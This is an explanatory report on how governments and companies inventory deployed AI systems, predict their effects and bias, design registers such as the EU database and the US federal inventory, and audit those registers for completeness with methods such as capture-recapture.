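# Keeping track of deployed AI systems and predicting their effects, including bias

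## What is being listed and what is being predicted

Governments and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to screen job applicants, answer the public's questions and help decide who receives benefits. Many of them keep an inventory, which is a list of the AI they run. US federal agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Many organisations also write an impact assessment before they release a new system, which is a structured account of whom it may affect and how. With both records, an organisation can in principle find out what its AI does to people and whether it predicted those effects. Measuring how often organisations predict the effects correctly requires careful definitions of what counts as one system and what counts as a prediction.

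### Models, systems and use cases

An AI model is a trained program that turns inputs into outputs. A language model, for instance, takes in text and produces more text. An AI system is one or more models together with the software, rules and people involved in using them. A use case is one purpose an organisation uses a system for.

Suppose three organisations rent the same language model. An employer builds it into a hiring tool that scores CVs, and a recruiter interviews the twenty applicants with the highest scores. A water company connects it to a telephone helpline, where it uses the company's manuals to answer callers' questions. A benefits office uses it to summarise claim files for the caseworkers who decide the claims, and a year later starts using the same software to draft letters to claimants. That makes one model, three systems and four use cases. Someone can miss out on a job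 because of a bad CV score, or lose an income because a summary left out a disability, and nobody could predict either harm by studying the model alone.

Real inventories contain the same pattern on a larger scale. Government Executive (2026) counted 102 US federal use cases that ran on some version of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. A fault in a shared model could affect many of those uses at once, whereas a badly written instruction at one agency would cause harm only there. This is one reason to list uses as well as products. The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as a specific scenario in which an agency develops, buys or uses AI to carry out its mission, improve its decisions or benefit the public.

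These definitions make the line between model and system look more settled than it is. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents. They found 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term but only 43 of an AI model. They propose that a model consists of its architecture and its trained parameters (the numbers it learned from data), and that a system adds other components, including an interface. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act draws a similar line. Under the proposed definitions, further training changes the model, while rewriting an instruction changes only the system. The distinction can determine who is held responsible for a harm. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, over obscene material because it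 found that their additions had led the underlying model to produce it.

The definition of a system should also include people, though technical definitions often omit them. A caseworker who reads the whole file will catch omissions that one with ten minutes per claim will miss. Test results also depend on what surrounds the model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on the test's format, so a model's good score on a multiple-choice test may not hold for the helpline.

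### Four kinds of prediction

Someone who warns that the hiring tool "will be unfair" could mean several things, and different evidence would bear on each.

The weakest claim is that a harm is possible, for example that the tool could turn away good applicants because they took years off to raise children. One documented case proves this claim, but no number of months without a case disproves it, since the harm may still occur. A claim that a list of possible harms is complete can be disproved, for example if the assessment names four types of harm and a fifth occurs. The list's coverage is the share of actual harms whose types it named beforehand. An assessor can achieve perfect coverage by listing every imaginable harm, so the figure means little unless the length of the list is also considered.

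A prediction about the size of a measured bias includes a number. Suppose the employer expects the tool to reject 10% of qualified women and 6% of qualified men, a gap of 4 points. In use, it rejects 9% of the women and 8% of the men. Whether this refutes the prediction depends on how many people the employer has measured. With 500 qualified applicants of each sex, the 95% margin of error around the observed 1-point gap is about 3.5 points, so a true gap of 4 points is still plausible. With 5,000 of each, the margin shrinks to about 1.1 points and the prediction has failed. In practice, this is hard to check because employers seldom learn which of the people they rejected were qualified.

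Predictions of how often a failure will occur need a count of exposure, meaning the amount of use over which the failures are counted. Suppose the water company expects dangerous advice in one call in 1,000. If that rate is right, the chance of finding no failures in 3,000 randomly chosen calls is about 5%. Finding none would therefore suggest that the predicted rate was too high, and finding a dozen would show that it was far too low.

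Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, do not supply such rates. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) concludes that current safety benchmarks cover a limited range of risks and do not estimate the probability of real-world hazards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

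The most ambitious predictions concern how people's lives will change. The benefits office might forecast that the system will get claimants their money two weeks sooner and that fewer will fall behind on rent as a result. To test this, somebody has to estimate what would have happened without the system, for example by comparing the office with similar offices that do not use it. If rent arrears fall equally at all of them, the forecast about rent was wrong.

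Success at one kind of prediction does not ensure success at another. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) follows the same job applicants across several employers that used models from one supplier, pymetrics. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten. Each employer could have measured its own tool perfectly and still missed this, because the harm of being rejected everywhere is visible only when someone combines the employers' records.

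### What bias means and where it comes from

Bias here means a systematic difference in how a system treats or serves groups of people. The word covers at least three different complaints.

Unequal error rates mean that the system makes mistakes about one group more often than about another. Unequal allocation means that one group receives less of something, such as interviews or payments, whether or not the system has made any mistakes. One can occur without the other. For example, suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, with 50 qualified people in the first and 20 in the second, and a tool rejects every unqualified applicant and 10% of the qualified ones in each group. The error rates are identical, but the tool passes 45 people from the first group and 18 from the second. Whether that is unfair depends partly on why the groups have different numbers of qualified applicants, and some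 formulas for measuring fairness count this result as unfair while others do not.

Demeaning portrayal is a different sort of complaint because it doesn't depend on a decision. If the benefits office's software drafts letters that address claimants with foreign names as suspected cheats, those claimants are wronged even if they all get paid. Error rates and payment totals would not reveal this. Somebody has to read the letters, and readers may disagree about which ones are insulting.

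People usually blame a model's bias on its training data. A hiring model trained on one region's applicants may make poor predictions about everyone else, and a model trained on a firm's past choices will tend to repeat them. The choice of target, the thing the model learns to predict, can do as much damage and is harder to spot. Coston, Holstein and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, give the example of courts that want to know who will reoffend. Developers often train the models on re-arrests, because arrests leave a record. But police arrest some racial groups more often even for crimes that those groups commit at much the same rate as others. A model can therefore predict re-arrest accurately but reoffending poorly, and checking its predictions against later arrests will not reveal the problem.

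Evaluators can catch this by checking predictions against a separate outcome. Coston and colleagues describe an attempt to do this for a tool that scores reports of child abuse by predicting whether the authorities will remove the child from home. Its evaluators found that children with high scores were also at greater risk of emergency treatment or a hospital stay for injuries. This is some evidence that the score tracks harm to children as well as the habits of social workers, though hospital records are also incomplete.

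Design is another source of harm. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) examines 774 AI cases, 261 of which involved harm, and traces many harms to a gap between the performance a task needs and the performance a model can reach. Moderately accurate speech recognition is good enough for reading a voicemail but not for a court transcript. If its errors fall mostly on speakers with a particular accent, a bias that is a nuisance in voicemail becomes serious in court. Repairs after the fact are unreliable, and Saxena and colleagues note that methods for removing bias can sometimes amplify it when the data are severely biased.

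The setting in which a system is used also matters. A system can work well at release and badly two years later because the law has changed, different people have started to apply, or applicants have learned how to get a favorable result from the tool. A difference between the cases used to test a system and those it handles in use is called distribution shift.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Effects that depend this heavily on the setting are easier to observe after launch than to predict, but by then the system may be hard to change. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described this problem in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow", as quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018). Before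 launch, the benefits office could drop its summarising software in an afternoon. Dropping it would be harder three years later, after the office has cut the staff who used to read the files, signed a long contract and built other software on top of it.

Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem, which they call the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may choose useless or harmful measures if they act early, but may leave people unprotected if they wait for firm evidence.

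The dilemma is only a tendency. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that industrial democracies have managed many new technologies rather well, mostly where the mechanism of harm was already familiar, as when a new kind of engine emits known pollutants. They have done worse where the harm depends on how people respond to a technology, or where the technology's capabilities are broad and loosely defined. A general-purpose language model fits both descriptions. Some harms are still foreseeable, such as a hiring tool's tendency to repeat past discrimination, and an assessor has little excuse for missing them.

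*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that Collingridge did not think the problem was insoluble. He leaned towards reversible choices, which meant keeping several options open and preferring technology that tolerates mistakes. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two solutions: keeping regulation flexible enough to follow the evidence, and predicting possible futures as early as one can.

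Both depend on a list, because an organisation cannot correct a system it does not know it runs, and it cannot check a forecast without knowing which system the forecast was about, when that system went live and how many people it has affected since. The list also has to stay comparable from year to year. NASA's entries in the federal inventory rose from 18 to 425 in a single year, and a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the rise came from changes in reporting, with no major change in use. Someone who treated those figures as a measure of exposure would conclude that NASA's use of AI had grown more than twentyfold. Some agencies also do not maintain the ID numbers that link an entry to its earlier versions, so it may be impossible to match a forecast made under one name with outcomes recorded under another.

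### Why accuracy is hard to score

Even with a perfect list, a prediction that did not come true may have been a good one, because the warning may have led people to prevent the harm. Civilian nuclear power is the standard example. *Social Control of Technological Risks* contrasts the cataclysm that many people expected in the 1970s with a record of very few deaths outside Chernobyl. It credits much of the difference to precautions such as backup systems, training and close monitoring, which the widespread fear of accidents helped to bring about. Warnings that worked in this way shouldn't be marked down, but other warnings failed because the danger was never there. A forecaster can make the two easier to tell apart by stating the condition ("if caseworkers see only the summary, they will miss one disability in fifty"), and the office can help by recording what it changed in response. If it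 then has caseworkers read the full file, the original forecast goes untested and should be left unscored.

Many harms also go unrecorded. A rejected applicant rarely knows that software was involved, let alone that it made a mistake. Bengio and colleagues observe that systematic data on the frequency and severity of harms remain limited, even for well-documented harms such as AI-assisted fraud. Suppose an assessor predicts that 200 claimants will lose money through faulty summaries, and exactly 200 do, but only one in twenty complains. The office counts ten complaints and decides that the assessor exaggerated twentyfold. Under-reporting therefore makes predictions of safety look more accurate than they were. It also limits public databases of AI incidents, which can include only what somebody noticed and reported.

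Forecasters create the remaining difficulty themselves when they write vague predictions such as "The system may disadvantage some groups," which is compatible with anything that could happen. There is a respectable case for writing this way. Genus and Stirling describe a school of thought, responsible innovation, whose members explore possibilities and deliberately avoid predictions to keep alternatives in view. That is a sensible way to design a system, but it leaves an evaluator with no prediction to score. Official forms can encourage vagueness. For deployed uses that an agency classes as high-impact, OMB asks for a free-text description of potential impacts and how the agency identified them, but it has no field for the likelihood or size of those impacts.

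A testable prediction specifies the group, the measure, the size of the effect and the date by which it should appear. Adding a probability is more honest but makes the prediction harder to refute, because either outcome is consistent with a 10% chance of harm. Only a collection of such forecasts can show whether an assessor is well calibrated, meaning that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. An office that writes one impact assessment a year, with one probability in it, would need decades to judge its assessor's calibration.

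## Deciding which AI systems to list and what to record about them

The people who design an inventory of AI systems also decide which harms anyone can check for later. In September 2020, Amsterdam and Helsinki became the first cities to publish AI registers. Critics later objected that both cities had listed uncontentious municipal uses and left out sensitive ones such as welfare fraud detection and predictive policing, as Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato recount in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026). Even if every entry was accurate, residents could not have used the registers to find the systems most likely to do damage.

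### What counts as one entry

A list of models is short, and it suits facts that stay the same wherever a model runs, such as the data its developer trained it on. In *AI Model Registries* (2024), McKernon, Glasser and colleagues propose national registries of this kind for the most capable models. Developers would report a model's size, training data, computing power and test results before releasing it. These reports would help a government follow what developers are building, but they would not show that a benefits office had begun using one of those models to summarise claims.

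Listing systems fits the way organisations buy software and the way the EU AI Act assigns duties, but it is hard to decide where a system ends. An employer might use one tool to extract facts from CVs, another to score them and a third to sort the scores, and then describe each as minor. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would prevent this by requiring the employer to consider whether the tools together shape the outcome. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems* explains that the same principle applies to AI agents, which are programs that take a series of actions for a user.

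The US federal inventory lists use cases. These are the unit most directly tied to harm, because they record what somebody does with the software and to whom, but they are also the easiest to count inconsistently. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that some agencies listed the statistical programming languages R and Stata as use cases, occasionally more than once, while others did not list them. Grouping similar uses makes a list easier to read but can hide a sensitive use among routine ones. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) provides individual and consolidated use cases in separate files.

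Listing AI by use case works best for checking predictions, provided that each entry links to separate records of the system and model behind it. The hiring tool, helpline and benefits software described earlier would then share one model record. If the model's developer reported a fault, updating that record would be enough to alert everyone who relies on the model.

### Which software counts as AI

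The AI Act covers a machine-based system that, among other conditions, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) created a new problem by excluding some systems that the Commission accepts can infer. Paragraph 42 excludes systems that improve or speed up established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods", because the Commission considers that they do not go beyond basic data processing. It adds that many years of established use may be a sign of this.

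Logistic regression is a formula that adds up weighted facts about a case and converts the total into a probability. Suppose a benefits office uses it to choose which claimants to investigate for fraud. The total, z, starts at −3. The formula adds 1.5 if the claimant has an irregular income and 1 if they moved home in the past year, and the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A claimant with neither feature scores 5%, and a claimant with both scores 38%. If the office investigates everyone who scores above 30%, the formula determines who is investigated. A neural network trained on the same records might pick out nearly the same people, and the office would have to treat it as AI.

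The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that paragraph 42 does not exclude the office's formula. In its view, the exclusion covers regression only when engineers use it to speed up other calculations, and paragraph 45 distinguishes that use from adjusting a model that makes decisions. This reading fits the Commission's nearby examples of weather simulation and satellite bandwidth. But paragraph 49 also excludes any system whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". Although the examples there are simple averages, a lender with a plain regression model could try to rely on the same wording.

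Much of the financial industry would benefit from a broad exclusion. Credit scoring, which the AI Act classes as high-risk, relies mainly on traditional techniques such as logistic regression, according to the European Banking Federation's *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024). Bertuzzi's *Inside the financial sector's uphill battle to escape the EU's AI Act* (2024) reports that in December 2024 banks were pressing for the exclusion while the Commission was telling national governments that it considered regression to be AI. Two months later, a disagreement between Commission departments over the same technique held up the guidelines, according to Bertuzzi's *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* (2025). Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) finds no obvious logic in which examples fall inside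 the definition and which fall outside. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

The AI Act's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules defined by people. A points table that officials wrote to decide eligibility for benefits could therefore be missing from both the EU database and any national register that copies the definition. Yet a faulty table can deprive a claimant of income just as a faulty trained model can.

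An organisation that wants to know how its software affects people should list any tool that scores or sorts people, makes recommendations or decisions about them, or talks to them. It should record the technique each tool uses in a separate field, so that a regression model stays on the list even though the law may treat it differently from a neural network. This makes the list longer, and someone will have to decide whether spreadsheets count. Limiting the list to tools that affect people at least excludes general statistical software such as R.

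### Where to set the risk threshold

Most register designs require more detail about systems above some level of risk, and some list only those systems. A high threshold saves work and keeps attention on the systems that matter most. But an office that rates a tool as low-risk is predicting that it will do little harm, and if low-risk tools stay off the list, nobody will go back to check the prediction.

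The wording of a threshold can also change which systems receive attention. The Biden administration asked US agencies to flag uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes affecting rights or safety. The Trump administration replaced this with "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is "the principal basis" for an outcome. Brookings matched more than 1,000 use cases across the two years. Of those flagged in 2024, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it, including nine that the Department of Justice uses in law enforcement. For more than half of the downgrades, agencies said the output was not the principal basis for a decision. The summarising software at the benefits office could go unflagged for the same reason, since a caseworker makes the decision, even though caseworkers cannot consider a disability they never learn about.

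Offices also apply the same wording differently. Two offices in the Department of Justice listed what appears to be the same tool, PATTERN, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend and has been linked to decisions about early release. One office rated it high-impact and the other did not. Immigration and Customs Enforcement used the "principal basis" test to remove uses from the high-impact class, while Customs and Border Protection kept the high-impact label on uses whose output was not the sole basis for action.

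As a compromise, the EU exempts some systems in listed high-risk areas from its high-risk rules but still requires companies to register them. Under Article 6(3) of the AI Act, a system can qualify for the exemption if, for instance, it performs only a narrow procedural task and does not materially influence the decision. A system that profiles people can never qualify. A company that claims the exemption must document its reasoning. In 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing the registration requirement, but Parliament and the Council restored it, as *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), keeps the requirement but deletes two fields from the form, including a short summary of why the company considered the system exempt. Outsiders will see which exemption the company chose but not its argument, although national authorities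 can ask for the full assessment.

Writing a short entry for every tool, and also a long one for each tool above the threshold, would preserve the evidence in a manageable amount of time. If an organisation has 200 tools, 20 of them high-risk, and each short entry takes 15 minutes and each long one 16 hours, the list would take 370 hours. Writing long entries for all 200 tools would take 3,200 hours.

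### Who reports, and how to find what they miss

The supplier of a system knows how it was built, and the organisation using it knows what it is for and whom it affects. The AI Act relies mainly on suppliers to register high-risk systems. Public authorities must also register when they use one, but private employers need not, so the EU database will list a hiring tool but not the companies that screen applicants with it. US agencies report their own uses, which is more informative about harm, but the Department of Defense and some intelligence agencies are exempt, and no agency has to report national security uses.

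General-purpose assistants make it harder to decide what to list because the user chooses the purpose. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a company that markets an assistant for almost any use is presumed to intend high-risk uses too, unless it excludes them clearly and consistently in all its materials. DLA Piper explains that an organisation that directs such an assistant to a high-risk purpose may take on the supplier's legal duties. A manager who starts using an office chatbot to rank job applicants is unlikely to know this, or to think of that use as launching an AI system.

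Self-reporting will miss some AI systems, so the person who keeps the inventory has to look for them, usually starting with procurement records. Contracts, invoices and card payments show what the organisation bought and from whom. The inventory keeper can then write to each supplier to ask which products contain AI. This method misses free tools and AI features that a supplier adds to old software in an update.

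The IT department can find some AI use in network logs by comparing the addresses that staff computers contact with a list of known AI services and counting the connections from each team. The logs don't show what the AI is used for, since a request to polish an email can look the same as a request to rank applicants. They also miss AI use on personal phones and any AI that runs on a supplier's own servers. Collecting the logs is a form of staff surveillance, so counting by team is better than counting by name.

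Surveys are useful because only the people who use a tool can explain what they use it for. Questions about tasks ("What do you use to shortlist applicants?") work better than asking whether someone uses AI, because many people don't know. Staff who expect punishment will keep quiet, so the organisation should promise an amnesty for tools declared by a certain date. Checking logs, contracts and survey answers can't prove that a list is complete, but an organisation can find where its reporting has failed by looking for tools that appear in the logs but not in the contracts.

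### When to renew an entry

US agencies must publish their inventories at least once a year. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers confirm or correct each entry twice a year. Either schedule is easy to enforce, but a supplier can replace the model inside a product several times between two reports. China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms instead require companies to update a filing within ten working days of a change. This keeps entries current only if somebody notices the change, so it makes sense to require both an update whenever the model, purpose or affected group changes and a fixed date on which the owner confirms that nothing else has changed.

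Each entry should also give the date each change happened and the date somebody recorded it. A 2025 German proposal by Lorenz, which Peljto and colleagues turned into a checklist for auditing registers, includes this feature. Suppose an office switches to a new model on 14 September and updates the list on the 16th. If a bad summary causes harm on the 15th, a list with only the later date would lead an investigator to blame the old model.

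Designers disagree about whether to list systems that are not in use. Lorenz would include only systems that are or have been in operation, after finding that just a quarter of those on one German platform were running. Others want planned systems included so that the public can object in time. A field showing whether each system is planned, running or retired can satisfy both sides. A list meant for checking predictions should include planned systems, because the forecast should be recorded before launch, and should keep retired ones, because some harms appear years later.

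### Eight designs compared

| Design | One entry is | What it covers | Basis and timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam and Helsinki | A municipal system | Systems the city chooses | City policy; since 2020 |
| Dutch national register | An algorithm | Government algorithms, with planned ones optional | National publication standard; since December 2022 |
| UK transparency records | An algorithmic tool | Tools that significantly influence decisions about the public, or deal with the public directly | Government policy; mandatory for central departments since 2024 |
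| Canada's federal register | An AI system | Federal systems, including some in development | Government policy; first published November 2025 |
| US federal inventory | A use case | All non-exempt uses, with extra fields for high-impact ones | AI in Government Act of 2020 and White House budget office rules; at least yearly |
| China's algorithm filing | An algorithm in a named service | Services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people | Binding rules; within ten working days of launch or change |
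| EU database | An AI system | Listed high-risk systems and those claiming exemption | AI Act; opening expected in the second half of 2027 |
| Bank model inventories | A model | Quantitative models used in the business, including regression | Supervisory guidance; confidential |

These lists differ in large part because they serve different readers. China's internet regulator wants to know which services can influence opinion, so it collects a self-assessment from each company and publishes only a brief entry. The Dutch register is meant to let citizens question their government. Its standard has a free-text field for data but no separate one for training data, so a reader may not be able to tell what data a model was trained on. The voluntary standard from Eurocities, a network of European cities, requires a description of the training data and has an optional field for biases in it. Neither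 the Dutch nor the Eurocities form has a place to attach a model card, the developer's description of a model and its limits.

Canadian officials compiled the first version of the country's AI register, which listed more than 400 systems, largely from documents the government already held, such as published impact assessments and answers to parliamentary questions. This is a quick way to start a register, but any gaps in the older documents carry over into it.

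Banks have the longest experience of keeping such inventories, and in some respects the best form for them. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another US bank regulator, issued guidance that defined a model broadly enough to include an ordinary regression. The same credit model could therefore appear in a bank's inventory but not in the EU's, if the broad reading of paragraph 42 prevails. The regulators asked banks to record each model's purpose, restrictions on its use, its inputs and any other models that feed it, the people responsible, and how long the bank expects the model to remain valid. Few public registers include a dated prediction like this last item.

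The EU database has the strongest legal basis of the European designs, but it is not yet open. The European Union postponed the rules that classify and govern high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not postpone the duty to register these systems under Article 49. Read literally, that duty has applied since 2 August 2026, although the rules defining which systems are high-risk do not yet apply. The database will not be available until the second half of 2027, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* (2026).

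Even then, it will have gaps. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Most entries will be public, as the European Commission's *Article 71* (2026) explains. But entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control will go into a closed section, so people affected by those systems will have to rely on regulators to read it.

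Filling in a register can be useful even if few outsiders read it. Peljto and colleagues cite Nieuwenhuizen's Dutch research, in which having to register a system pushed civil servants to consider whether it was justified, what its legal basis was and how they managed its risks. Watchdogs found the published entries of limited use. A register meant to help both groups may need a detailed internal entry and a shorter public one for each system.

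### Recording what systems share

A list of separate entries doesn't show which AI systems share a component, so the person keeping it also needs to record links between entries to trace a fault. *Ecosystem Graphs* (2023), by Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, shows how to do this on a large scale. It records datasets, models and applications, and links each one to those it depends on. By March 2023 the team had documented 262 of these assets from 63 organisations, with 356 dependencies between them.

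The same method works inside one organisation. The inventory links each use case to a system, each system to the models inside it, and each model to its supplier and any known training datasets. If a developer announces that version 7 of a model mishandles dates of birth, the inventory keeper can start at that version and follow the links to every affected use. This fails if entries name only the company that sold each product, because a dozen vendors may have built products on the same model. It also fails without version numbers, since some systems may still be running version 6.

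*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, documents 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with developers. Most of them run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. A company that buys agents from three vendors to avoid relying on one supplier may therefore still depend on a single model developer for all three.

Vendors often keep their components secret, so the buyer should use the contract to ask for their disclosure. Under EU law, the supplier of a high-risk system and the companies that provide its models or other components must agree in writing on what information and technical access those companies will provide. When a company turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the original supplier must disclose known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. These duties apply to hiring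 and benefits systems from December 2027. Until then, if a supplier declines to disclose its components, it is better to record the refusal than to leave the entry blank.

### Failures shared across systems

Links between entries matter because shared components can make systems fail the same people. Suppose three hiring tools each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will reject about 10 of every 10,000 qualified people who apply to all of them (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the tools run the same model with the same cut-off on the same CVs, all three will reject the same 1,000 people, though each employer would still measure a 10% error rate.

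Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, tested whether competing commercial services that classify text, images and speech fail on the same inputs. For each input in 11 datasets, they counted how many services got it wrong. The share of inputs that every service got wrong was regularly higher than would be expected if their mistakes were unrelated. When vendors improved their models, the improvements were mostly on inputs that a competitor already classified correctly, so people whom every service failed gained little.

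Some inputs are hard, and three unconnected models may all mistranscribe a mumbled word, so excess shared failure doesn't prove that models share a component. The study partly addresses this by comparing models with dermatologists on skin images. The models' shared failures differed by skin tone in a way that the dermatologists' did not, so the difficulty of the images is unlikely to fully explain them.

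The study measured wrong classifications in test data, not how often people are turned away by every employer in a market. The pymetrics hiring records described earlier are more direct evidence of such rejections, but they cannot show how many were mistakes. To measure both the rejections and the mistakes among them, a regulator would need the dependency records to find employers that use the same model, and then those employers' decisions about the same applicants.

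### A sample entry

The entry below is for the invented benefits office and its summarising software. The names and numbers are also invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| ID | BEN-014 (permanent; the office never reuses an ID) |
| Purpose | Summarises disability claim files for the caseworkers who decide the claims |
| Owner | Head of claims |
| Status and dates | Live since 3 March 2025. New model version on 14 September 2026, recorded 16 September. Next confirmation due 14 March 2027 |
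| Role in the decision | Caseworker reads the summary first and can open the full file; about ten minutes per claim |
| People affected | About 400 claimants a week; a fifth have a carer or relative acting for them |
| Technique | Language model with written instructions; the office has not trained it further |
| Dependencies | ClaimBrief 5.2 from Harrow Systems, built on Orrin Labs model L-7 (L-6 until 14 September 2026). BEN-021, which drafts letters to claimants, uses the same software and model. Training data: supplier declined to say |
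| Risk level and reason | High. An omitted disability could cost a claimant their income |
| Forecast on file | Dated 17 February 2025, for model L-6: summaries will omit a recorded disability in no more than 1 file in 200. New forecast for L-7 due before the next confirmation |

The office can use the dates and weekly volume to work out how many files a model has summarised. Model L-6 was in use for 80 weeks and summarised about 32,000 files, and the office can test the February 2025 forecast only against those files. If L-7 starts leaving out disabilities, the office can see from the dependency field that it should check the letters as well.

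## Checking whether the list is complete and up to date

A 2023 California law requires agencies to report any high-risk automated system, meaning one that assists or replaces human decisions with serious effects on people, such as decisions about jobs, health care or criminal justice. According to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), 198 of 204 agencies replied to the first inventory and none reported such a system. Yet the agencies that replied included the state prison service and the employment department. CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* points out that the prison service had used COMPAS, a tool that scores prisoners, for at least a decade. The employment department's fraud detection system had paused benefits for 600,000 people in the last week of 2020.

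The second report, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), lists six systems in use, including COMPAS and a fraud detection tool for unemployment claims. The department questioned agencies more closely this time, but it describes interviewing only those that had reported a high-risk system. Six agencies then withdrew their entries. The procedure was better at removing doubtful entries than at finding missing ones, because an agency that wrongly answered "none" would not have been interviewed, and each agency still decides for itself whether its software meets the definition.

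Anyone who keeps or relies on an inventory can check it by comparing it with a second source, counting the answers missing from its entries, and following the same system from one edition to the next. All three checks are necessary, because a list can have every field filled in and still omit half the systems.

### Comparing the list with a second source

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, read documents and interviewed officials to look for gaps in the AI inventory of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the inventory, which listed 126 active uses in June 2025, left out several tools that criminal investigators used to gather information online. It also left out the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities. Officials said they hadn't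 known that ID.me was using AI.

Searching contracts could uncover more cases like this. IRS procurement staff warned that a keyword search would miss some, because contracts tend to describe the result the agency wants rather than the technology. GAO suggested asking the AI governance team for better search terms. The IRS also had contract software with an AI-assisted search of full documents, but as of May 2025 procurement officials had no plans to search existing contracts for AI.

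GAO's auditors also compared the date each use began with the date it was added to the list, which takes little work if the entries record both. They found 43 IRS uses that began before August 2022 but were not listed until 2023 or later. The first public inventory, in August 2022, had ten entries. If all 43 belonged in that inventory, it included fewer than one in five of the IRS's uses. Some may not have belonged, since the rules kept changing. For example, federal guidance required agencies to list every regression model in 2023 but not in 2024.

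Researchers without access to internal records usually have to compare one published list with another, and published lists can omit entries. In December 2024 the IRS published 49 entries while its internal inventory had 107, because agencies may withhold sensitive uses and some research.

Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, assembled 8,368 records covering 72 countries. For seven of those countries, they could compare a national inventory with an international collection. They found 490 possible matches by comparing names, organisations, web addresses, dates and descriptions, and confirmed 81 after checking each by hand. Norway had the greatest overlap. Of the 65 Norwegian records in Public Sector Tech Watch, a European collection, 48 also appeared in Norway's own inventory of 179. For the UK, the same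 collection had 135 records and the national register had 133, but only six matched. They probably missed some matches because a system can have a different name in each list, so the match counts are minimums.

### Estimating how many systems are on neither list

Comparing two overlapping lists can also give a rough estimate of how many systems are missing from both. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They mark and release one catch, then later take a second. If three-quarters of the second catch have marks, the first catch probably included about three-quarters of the fish in the lake.

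Let n1 and n2 be the number of entries in two inventories, m the number of entries in both, and N the unknown total number of systems. The share of the second inventory that also appears in the first, m/n2, estimates the share of all systems that are in the first, n1/N. Setting these shares equal and solving for N gives the estimate N = n1 × n2 / m. The illustrative estimates below use Das and Guha's counts but do not come from their paper.

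For Norway, the estimate is 179 × 65 / 48, or about 242 systems. The two lists contain 196 different systems between them, so about 46 would be on neither. The 95% range is roughly 210 to 270, counting only chance error. The uncertainty is larger than that because the formula assumes that a system on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. A well-publicised system is likely to be on both, and the people compiling one list may have copied from the other. Either would make the estimate too low, while failing to notice that two entries describe the same system would make it too high.

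For the Netherlands, 1,507 × 168 / 9 gives about 28,000 systems, but there is no good reason to believe this estimate. With so few matches, small errors change the result greatly. If Das and Guha missed nine more matches, the estimate would fall by half. A more basic problem is that the lists cover different things. About 91% of the Dutch register's records describe systems in operation, while about 41% of those in Public Sector Tech Watch describe pilots.

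To see how this breaks the formula, suppose a country has 1,000 routine algorithms and 100 pilots. Its national register lists 900 of the routine algorithms and 10 of the pilots, and an international collection lists 50 pilots and nothing else. About five pilots would appear on both lists, so the formula gives 910 × 50 / 5 = 9,100 systems, more than eight times the true number. The estimate is too high because the register lists only a tenth of the pilots, and the formula applies that fraction to all systems.

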